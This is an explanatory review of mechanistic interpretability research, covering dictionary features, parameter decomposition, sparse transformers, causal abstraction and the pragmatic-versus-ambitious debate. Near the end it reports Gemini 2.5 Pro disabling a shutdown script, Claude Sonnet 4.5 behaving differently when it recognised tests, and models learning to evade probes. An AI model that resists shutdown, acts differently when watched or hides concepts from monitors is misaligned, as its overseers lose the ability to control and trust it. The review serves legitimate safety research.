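Engels and colleagues proposed a version of superposition that allows for such features. The activation vector is a sum

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i V_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a short list of numbers and the matrix $V_i$ places it in a small subspace of its own, nearly perpendicular to the others. An ordinary dictionary is the special case in which every list has one number. Engels and colleagues recovered the larger subspaces by grouping the entries of an ordinary dictionary, and several groups developed related methods in 2026.

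Much of this work comes from Goodfire, which published *The Neural Geometry Series* in May 2026. In one part, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Bhalla, Geiger and colleagues (2026) examine how the straight directions of a sparse autoencoder can capture curved structures. Each feature gives only a partial view of a curve, so they built a pipeline that uses the features to find curves that nobody specified in advance. In July, Goodfire followed with block-sparse featurizers for vision models. In these, entries switch on and off in groups, so the basic unit is a small subspace instead of a direction.

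Another part of the series covers steering, which usually means adding a direction to an activation. This moves the activation in a straight line, which can leave the curve. On a circle of months, the straight path from January to July passes through the centre, which represents no month, while a path along the circle passes through the months between them. Goodfire reports that steering along curves changes behaviour more cleanly than the usual method, and that the shape of the internal curve closely matches how the model's behaviour changes. *Belief Manifolds and How to Steer Along Them*, a post on LessWrong, takes a similar approach, and its author hopes to apply it to a model's belief that it is being tested.

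Feucht and colleagues found a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. This suggests that circles are useful beyond calendar tasks and models trained only to add. The pathway Haiku uses to find the last digit of 36 + 59 also adds modulo 10, although Lindsey and colleagues described it in terms of separate dictionary features.

*Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (2026) generalises the idea further by treating a feature as a function defined over a curve or surface, rather than a number or a point.

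Finding a curve is easiest when researchers already know what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues could average activations for each character count because they could count the characters in any text, but nobody can do the same for a concept without an obvious scale. An automatic search would remove part of the difficulty, though someone would still have to interpret the curves it finds. Goodfire calls such a search "only half the battle", because researchers also need to know what the model computes with the curves.

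## Circuits built from weights instead of activations

Neurons, dictionary features and circles are all patterns in a network's activations, which depend on the text as well as the network. Suppose a layer doubles every vector it receives. A sparse autoencoder trained on those vectors might find one feature for legal documents and another for recipes, because the text falls into those groups. The layer treats both groups alike, so the features would describe the text but not what the layer does. Autoencoders also find readable features in networks with random weights, which gives some support to the concern that features may describe the text rather than the network's computation.

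Weights are the same for every input, so they are a natural place to look for the network's own computation. But a weight matrix in even a small language model contains hundreds of thousands of numbers and has no obvious parts. Some researchers divide the weights of an ordinary trained network into pieces, while others train networks with so few nonzero weights that people can read them directly.

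### Splitting a weight matrix

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, $\theta^*$, and writes it as a sum of lists of the same length, called parameter components:

$$\theta^* = \sum_c P_c$$

A network's weights can be split into components in endless ways. Braun and colleagues look for the split that gives the shortest description of the network's behaviour on each input. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

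Take a layer whose inputs are always multiples of $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$, with the weight matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = A + B$$

On $(1, 1)$, $A$ outputs $(4, 4)$ and $B$ outputs zero, so deleting $B$ would change nothing. On $(1, -1)$, $A$ outputs zero and $B$ outputs $(2, -2)$. The layer therefore needs only one component for each of these inputs. If we split $W$ into its two rows instead, the pieces still add up to $W$, but the layer needs both of them for each input. Each 3 in $W$ is the sum of a 2 from $A$ and a 1 from $B$, so these components can't be found by looking at single weights.

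$A$ and $B$ also have rank one. Each matrix can be written as $u v^T$, where $v$ is the single direction it reads and $u$ is the single direction it writes to.

The original method used gradients to estimate which components mattered. It was expensive, because every component was as large as the whole network. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and tests their importance by removing them. A helper network predicts an importance $g_c$ for each subcomponent at each token, from 0 (dispensable) to 1 (necessary). During training, the method replaces $W$ with

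$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on. If its importance is 0, any share of it may remain, and the network's output should be the same whatever that share is.

The random shares prevent decompositions that give the right outputs only when the unnecessary pieces are fully off. Suppose that a decomposition of the matrix above consists of two copies of $A$, one of $-A$, and $B$, which still add up to $W$. The helper network could mark one copy of $A$ as the only necessary piece on $(1, 1)$ and the other copy on $(2, 2)$. With everything else off, both outputs would be right. But if the second copy is also on, the output for $(1, 1)$ is $(8, 8)$ instead of $(4, 4)$. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme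 case, a decomposition with a separate component for every training example, which could reproduce every output but would be only a lookup table.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Earlier work had applied these methods mainly to toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire or the MATS research programme, decomposed an entire small language model. They found random shares too lenient, so their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the shares that do the most damage. It minimises

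$$\beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}$$

where the $\beta$s are fixed weights. The first two terms measure how far the predictions move from the original model's under each kind of share. The last is the squared difference between the original matrices and the sum of the subcomponents. For a single subcomponent with importance $g_t$ at token $t$, the other two are proportional to

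$$\sum_t g_t^{\,p} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t g_t^{\,p} \log_2\Big(1 + \sum_{t'} g_{t'}^{\,p}\Big)$$

where $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. The importance term keeps the number of necessary subcomponents low. The frequency term discourages a subcomponent from combining unrelated jobs. If every importance is 0 or 1, a subcomponent that the model needs on eight tokens costs $8 \log_2 9 \approx 25.4$, while two that it needs on four tokens each cost 18.6 in total.

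The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of them matter at any one token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of its weights switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

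| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important subcomponents, random shares of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important subcomponents only | 2.94 | 12% |

A description that uses only the important pieces therefore matches a much less trained model. Deliberately searching for damaging shares does more harm. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want better but not perfect robustness, because thousands of inactive pieces each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and a search can make this noise add up by removing only the pieces that push in one direction.

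The helper network's listed layer sizes imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, so scaling the method takes a lot of compute. Nobody has interpreted the helper network, but this doesn't invalidate the subcomponents, because anyone can switch them off in the model and measure the result.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLP layers with either VPD subcomponents or transcoders. With the same number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did, and this held for all three ways of counting the parts. VPD has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained on the model's final predictions, whereas ordinary transcoders are trained only to reproduce each layer's output.

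Training transcoders on the final predictions too removed VPD's advantage but made the transcoders fragile. The best of them increased the loss by about 0.2 when given the original model's activations, as in training, compared with about 0.4 for VPD. When each transcoder instead received the others' imperfect output, the increase was around 3, while VPD's hardly changed. Transcoders trained on imperfect input failed on clean input, so they had probably learned to correct one another's errors as well as to imitate the model.

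To compare how readable VPD subcomponents and ordinary transcoder features are, the team showed a language model several texts that activate one of them and one text that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The subcomponents scored about as well as the features, but only when the team ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD also seems to avoid the splitting that affects dictionaries. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the entries they had. However, VPD may find different subcomponents each time it is run. Across random seeds, the directions that subcomponents write to had an average best cosine similarity of only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. This weakens another piece of evidence against splitting.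 Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, but that could be because few had any match at all.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, it is harder to claim that VPD has found the network's own parts.

### Attention across several heads

Attribution graphs usually freeze attention, and treating each head as a unit can miss functions that several heads share. VPD splits the query and key matrices without regard to head boundaries. Each attention score is then a sum with one term for each pair of query and key subcomponents. The model's second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, so there are only 720 pairs.

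One pair is active on nearly every token and directs attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's query half sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it. One head looks like an ordinary previous-token head, but it does not account for all of the behaviour.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with key subcomponents for "it" and "there". Together they help the model recognise phrases like "there is", which have different continuations from "she is". A verb sometimes attends by mistake to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. These results explain why the heads attend where they do, which the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku could not. But a larger model would have many more pairs, and this analysis covers only a few behaviours in one layer.

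### The princess and her crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents responsible and linked them in an attribution graph. Six subcomponents were enough to produce "her" with everything else switched off. They form two pathways. One carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and the other detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

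With these six subcomponents alone, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the full model, because everything that favours other words is missing. When the team searched for the most damaging way to switch parts of the rest back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph optimised to withstand such searches needed 150 subcomponents and kept the probability at 0.443. It contains the same two main pathways, but the team did not try to explain all of it.

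The prompt "The prince lost" gave a similar graph with 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the first graph. The version reduced to six subcomponents includes some that respond in both male and female contexts. Running the princess prompt with only those six makes the model predict "his", which suggests that the male pronoun is the default.

The gap between six and 150 matters for other work on circuits because most search methods test a circuit with everything outside it removed or fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore think many published circuits are too small. The indirect-object circuit had a related problem, since a smaller version matched the model's average score better than the full circuit did. However, some of the 150 may matter only under contrived combinations of removals. Six is clearly too few to fully explain the prediction, but the right number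 could be well below 150.

As in other attribution graphs, the edges are estimated from gradients. They show how strongly one piece influences another on this prompt, but not the function that connects them, so the graph can't be run in place of the model.

The team also tried editing the model directly, on a case they chose because it looked easy. Several subcomponents respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The team changed the direction that one of these subcomponents writes to, so that the model would finish emoticons with "o" to make a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples had fewer side effects. Fine-tuning with only ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more.

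Parameter decomposition would first have to work on models as large as those dictionaries already handle before it could replace dictionary features. It would also need a clearer practical advantage, such as edits that beat fine-tuning or correct predictions about text unlike the training data. The best argument for it so far is that its components come from the original weights, which makes it harder to get the right output from a different computation than the model's, as a transcoder can.

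### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can also change the network instead of the method of analysis. An early example is the softmax linear unit (SoLU) of 2022, a modified neuron that people found easier to interpret than ordinary ones. It multiplies each neuron's input by that input's softmax share within the layer. Inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05, so one strong neuron reduces the others to almost zero. But a later rescaling step can amplify these small values, so the network may still use them for features that an observer would overlook.

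In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations.

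For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between two ways to continue a line of code, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with all other nodes fixed at their average activations. A node is a single neuron, attention head channel or residual stream channel, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

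The factor of 16 probably overstates the difference. A dense model's residual stream has no natural axes, so a concept that occupies one direction may involve hundreds of channels, and the count includes them all. Arora and colleagues shrank circuits in a dense model about 100-fold just by measuring neurons at a different point. A fairer comparison would use the best set of directions for the dense model too.

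### Closing a quotation mark

Python strings can start with a single or double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the current token attends to the opening mark.
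3. The head uses the second neuron as its value. It copies a positive or negative number to the current token, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

This account is complete down to individual weights, unlike the indirect-object circuit, whose nodes were whole heads. But it is complete only for this task. The main parts of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues also found that some of the nodes respond to other things in ordinary code.

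Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts a double bracket if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average drops to 0.1 and the model closes only one. The circuit predicts this mistake on long lists and the opposite mistake after an unclosed bracket in an earlier comment, and the real model makes both. These predictions are better evidence for the circuit than its size, because they concern inputs not used to find it.

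This summary simplifies the circuit. The researchers merged some redundant parts by hand, and the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in Gao and colleagues' model and another sparse model. It reports individual explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense models. The share among nonzero weights is the more informative measure, because if zeros count as explained, a network with one nonzero weight in 1,000 is 99.9% explained even when none of its nonzero weights are.

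### What a sparse network can say about a dense one

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, sparser models have smaller circuits but make worse predictions. Increasing the total size improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to train leading models this way, so the circuits are mainly useful if ordinary networks contain similar circuits.

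There is some evidence that dense models use the same circuits as sparse ones. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, as expected if they use the averaging circuit, though a dense model could lose count for other reasons. Sparse and dense models may still work differently. In the Clock and Pizza networks, a change to the attention mechanism was enough to alter how a network's answers depended on its inputs, and setting 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero is a much larger change.

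Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

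These experiments show that the bridges can find a direction in the dense model that affects the right behaviour, but not that the dense model computes its answer as the sparse one does. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so the objections to learned features also apply to it. A more demanding test would be to choose a set of tasks in advance, use the sparse circuits to predict which unusual inputs the dense model gets wrong, and check whether those predictions are more accurate than those of someone who has seen only the dense model's behaviour. If they were, it could be worth training a readable model of a narrow behaviour such as refusal, which Gao and colleagues suggest as a goal that requires less compute.

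## Whether features and circuits are the right level of analysis

Researchers have split networks into neurons, attention heads, dictionary features, curves and parameter components, and each kind of part has yielded circuits that pass some tests. These results leave open whether explaining a network means finding such parts at all. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The goal of a cash register, for example, is to add up prices. Its algorithm might be to add the digits from right to left and carry. Its implementation is the cogs or chips that run the algorithm. Two registers can run the same algorithm on different hardware.

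A neural network's weights and activations are its implementation, and the task it was trained to do is the closest thing it has to a goal. People who study features and circuits look for the algorithm between these two levels, with features as its variables and circuits as its steps. Critics doubt that such an algorithm exists, that experiments can identify it, that a person could understand it, or that anyone needs it.

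### Does everything a network knows take the form of features?

*The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), by Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates two claims that people often confuse. The weak claim is that networks represent many things as directions, and the strong claim is that everything a network computes consists of operations on such directions. Smith considers the weak claim well supported but points out that more examples of it do little to establish the strong one.

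The difference matters for the plan, raised in *Toy Models of Superposition*, to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. The plan works only if the list is complete and people can understand every entry. Even if the strong claim is true, people might not understand every entry. For example, a program that repeats a step 20 times keeps a counter, which has a precise job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network devoted a direction to such a counter, someone who looked at the texts that activate that direction might see no pattern.

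A larger dictionary of features can be a worse description of a model than a smaller one. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes, using six directions, one for each colour and each shape. A dictionary with nine entries could give every combination its own entry, such as "red circle". It would reconstruct the activations perfectly but would not show that the model represents colour and shape separately.

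Smith's most general objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess player might look up an explicit rule for how knights move. But looking up and applying a rule also takes know-how, and if that know-how required another explicit rule, the chain would never end. Some machinery must therefore behave correctly without consulting a rule, and Dennett calls what it knows tacit. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that may rank one move above another because it searched 200 moves ahead. The ranking comes from the whole search, and the program need not store the reasons for it anywhere. On this view, circuits may be more fundamental than features, which may only be by-products of some circuits.

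The AlphaZero example doesn't show that a trained network holds knowledge in this way, because an ordinary program written by people runs the search and calls on the network to judge positions. Smith himself would be surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model. A step-by-step description of the search procedure would also explain the choice of move well, so tacit knowledge is a much smaller problem for circuits than for a catalogue of features.

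Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the field on more general grounds. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and understand, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is therefore well defined. An implicit explanation need not be a list of directions, so one can accept their view and still reject the strong claim.

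Smith says he would count a mechanism as evidence against the strong claim if it has a clear function but is hard to describe in terms of separate directions. He cites the circles that Engels and colleagues found. Defenders can widen the definition of a feature to include circles, but each such change makes the claim harder to refute. One reader of the essay also pointed out that existing methods may not be able to distinguish a network without a complete set of features from one whose features make no sense to people.

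In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong, and that the field had largely moved away from it. He still considers dictionaries useful for exploration. The remaining disagreement depends on whether one wants examples or guarantees. Finding a direction that makes a model deceive people provides an example, but failing to find one doesn't guarantee that the model isn't deceptive, because the behaviour could be tacit.

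### Matching an algorithm to a network

To show which algorithm a network runs, if it runs one, researchers often use causal abstraction, a framework for checking whether the network and a proposed algorithm respond the same way to matching interventions.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and someone proposes that it first computes $s = a + b$ and then adds $c$. On the input (1, 2, 3), $s$ is 3. On (4, 5, 1), it is 9. If we run the proposed algorithm on the first input but replace $s$ with 9, it outputs $9 + 3 = 12$. We then make the same swap in the network, replacing the activations thought to encode $s$ on the first input with those from the second, and check whether it also outputs 12. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

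To make the swap, one has to know where the network keeps $s$. Researchers use an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a new list of variables, one of which stands for $s$. They change that variable and convert the list back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)\ \text{with}\ s\ \text{replaced by}\ s'\big)$$

Suppose the layer holds the three inputs and a later layer adds them up. The map $\phi(a, b, c) = (a + b,\ b,\ c)$ turns (1, 2, 3) into (3, 2, 3). Replacing the first entry with 9 gives (9, 2, 3), which converts back to (7, 2, 3), and the network outputs 12, as predicted by an algorithm that adds $a$ and $b$ first. But the map $(a,\ b + c,\ c)$ works just as well for an algorithm that adds $b$ and $c$ first. The swaps therefore confirm two different orders of addition, even though the layer has not added anything yet.

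Both of these maps are linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, which the definition of causal abstraction permits, then any algorithm can be matched to any network under fairly weak assumptions. Two of these assumptions can be stated roughly. One is that different inputs give different activations, so a flexible enough map can compute anything about the input from them, including the answer. The other is that every possible output has some activation that produces it, so the map can convert the altered variables into an activation that gives whichever output the algorithm requires.

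Suppose a network is meant to output whether two letters match, but it always outputs "different". It would output "same" if one of its neurons became positive, which never happens on real inputs. A flexible map can use the other neurons to determine whether the letters match, then make that neuron positive whenever a swap between two inputs calls for "same". The network passes these tests without ever comparing the letters, because the map does the comparison.

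Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They trained nonlinear maps for language models with random weights and reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification, a task those models cannot do. They also repeated earlier experiments with distributed alignment search on the task of judging whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched. With linear maps, the first layer had been easier to match to the proposed algorithms. That pattern disappeared with more powerful maps, so it depended on the choice of map as well as on the network.

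The general result does not hold if the maps are restricted to linear functions. But restricting them this way means assuming that the network stores its variables in linear subspaces, which critics such as Smith question. If the assumption is false, researchers may miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the maps may be.

A finding from the same paper suggests a partial solution. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to match the network to the indirect-object algorithm perfectly, so a map's complexity is informative even when its accuracy isn't. Researchers could report the simplest map that works for the trained network alongside the simplest one that works for an untrained copy. The comparison would still depend on how they measure complexity, but it would show whether the algorithm fits the trained network more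 easily than the untrained one.

The architecture also gives an independent reason to expect linear storage. Each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can easily use information stored along a direction. Smith mentions this argument but gives more weight to the many linear directions whose effects researchers have confirmed.

### How much the evidence has to rule out

The two orders of addition form what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a set of explanations that we cannot tell apart with the available evidence. They recommend stating the class along with the explanation. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet. Likewise, swaps in one layer cannot settle the order of addition, but the weights of the next layer might. If sentiment and topic always change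 together in the data, however, no analysis of those data can separate a feature for one from a feature for the other.

They also sort claims by the kind of evidence required, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observation shows that activations and behaviour are correlated, and intervention shows that changing one changes the other. A counterfactual claim is about a particular case, such as what would have made the model refuse a prompt it answered. A sparse autoencoder's training supplies only observational evidence, though people often present its features as the model's concepts. Most circuit studies go one step further and intervene.

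Even a well-confirmed effect of disabling a part may not show what that part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Silencing one region of a finch's brain stops its song immediately, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region soon sings again. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions that depend on the silenced one, so its effect does not measure what that region itself contributes. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small cause the opposite problem, because they compensate when an experimenter removes other heads and so hide what those heads contributed.

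Hu and colleagues credit the distinction between being causally relevant and having a known role to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many other groups wrote that review. Some of them now favour very different research programmes, but they agree on the need for better evidence.

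Hu and colleagues also recommend that researchers treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the layer can still do the computation without it, and one who finds a pattern across a whole layer should check whether a few neurons are enough to produce it. They also recommend looking for whatever stays the same when conditions change. They cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the attention heads that carried it out changed. In another study, separately trained autoencoders learned different features that occupied similar subspaces.

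Results like these make underdetermination less worrying at Marr's algorithmic level. If several sets of heads run the same algorithm, a researcher who wants to identify the algorithm doesn't have to decide which set is the real circuit, though a researcher who plans to edit the weights does.

### The comparison with weather

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to the strategy of starting from small parts. They compare AI models to the weather, living things and human minds, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron.

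Hendrycks and Hiscott's most specific argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave things out. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, the model could have been vastly smaller. The explanation will tend to omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

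The argument is sound for a complete description of a model but weaker for an explanation of how it works. A paragraph can explain how to look up a number in a telephone directory, even though it can't hold the directory's contents. Similarly, much of a language model's size may be used to store facts, while the procedures that use them are simpler. We don't know how far a network separates facts from procedures, and a model might misbehave because of one obscure fact. So it may still be possible to explain particular behaviours, but a guarantee about all behaviours looks very hard to obtain.

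The comparison with weather can also support using features. Meteorologists explain storms with variables such as pressure and temperature, which summarise the behaviour of molecules. Features are an attempt to find similar variables for a neural network, where the individual weights correspond to the molecules. But physicists have good evidence that pressure is the right summary, and nobody has comparable evidence for dictionary features.

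Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, including a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. Researchers in a 2023 study spent months finding components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter to a decision. One study found that some of these maps barely changed when the researchers randomised layers of the model. That is a serious failure, but Barez and colleagues classify saliency maps separately from mechanistic methods, and the failure is weak evidence about circuits.

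*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the idea that such research has led to nothing. It says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models (an alternative to the transformer), and that Zeiler and Fergus used their 2013 study of an image network's internals to design a better classifier. But these examples show benefits for building models, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are mainly concerned with safety.

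They recommend representation engineering instead of circuits. In this approach, researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them to change a model's behaviour. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. They also note that models often keep their overall behaviour after losing entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part.

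Representation engineering is closer to work on features than the argument implies. A dictionary feature is also a pattern across many neurons, and researchers in both areas change a model's behaviour by adding directions to its activations. Representation engineers, however, choose a concept first and then look for its pattern, and they do not try to trace how the network computes it. Their results are therefore good evidence that one can control a behaviour without identifying its circuit, but they do not show that the circuit would be impossible to find.

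### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had worked on the ambitious programme but came to doubt it. On 30 November 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. Nanda explained the decision the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a proxy task, a version of the problem that can be measured on current models. It then tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to complicated ones only if those fail. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had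 confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

Their main example of useful work on a model's internals is Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests. The model showed no misbehaviour on the company's alignment tests, but when researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived the most effective direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

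*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons why full reverse engineering is still far off. Dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When an experiment removes part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Modern systems also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so their behaviour depends on many steps of sampled text instead of one pass through the network. The team had spent much of 2024 making dictionaries more accurate for a given sparsity, but felt that this taught them little about whether dictionaries were useful, and that they learned more by trying dictionaries on tasks.

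The team describes ambitious work as one bet among several and asks others to judge it by what it achieves on tasks. Nanda's own view seems bleaker. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field probably dead.

### The case for continuing

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself rather than his team. He compares behavioural tests to debugging with print statements, where each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue. He compares understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and argues that a fix may fail without warning if nobody knows why it works. Understanding why it works gives some idea of when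 it will stop working.

The Sonnet result illustrates his point. Subtracting a direction may have removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, or it may have caused some misbehaviour as a side effect. The 8% figure is consistent with either explanation, and it is hard to see how to distinguish them without learning more about what the direction does.

Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks clear measures of success. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its written explanation and check whether the model still performs well. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient. He notes that the indirect-object circuit of 2022 used over two dozen whole attention heads, while his group now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The comparison favours the newer work because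 his group trained its models to be readable, as he acknowledges. He also says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures proposed. These scores leave plenty of room for measurable progress, but they also show that full understanding is far away.

A commenter on his essay doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the detail relevant to one question doesn't solve the problem, the commenter argued, because being certain of the answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the aim is only to get more reliable answers, the commenter saw little reason to keep calling it ambitious.

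Another commenter defended the ambitious approach because training against a warning signal can make the signal unreliable. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an overview of the field for general readers, explains how. If training penalises a model for representing a concept along one direction but the concept still helps with its tasks, the model can learn to store it elsewhere. The probe then stops detecting the concept while the behaviour continues. Someone who understood the computation might be able to correct the cause of the behaviour instead, though nobody has yet demonstrated this on a large model.

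Others object to using proxy tasks to choose research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* complains that studies of internals now have to beat methods that ignore internals, so work survives if it improves a score, whether or not it adds to anyone's understanding. The DeepMind team's proposal partly meets this objection because it accepts successful predictions as a proxy task. Researchers can show that they understand a mechanism by predicting which small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour.

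*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* offers a compromise in which an AI system does the interpreting. In its main example, one part of the system compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another part predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. People can ask the system questions. Such a system can improve with more data and computing power, but it is also a network that nobody understands. Astral Codex Ten warns that related systems, which describe activations in plain English, tend to guess when they lack the information.

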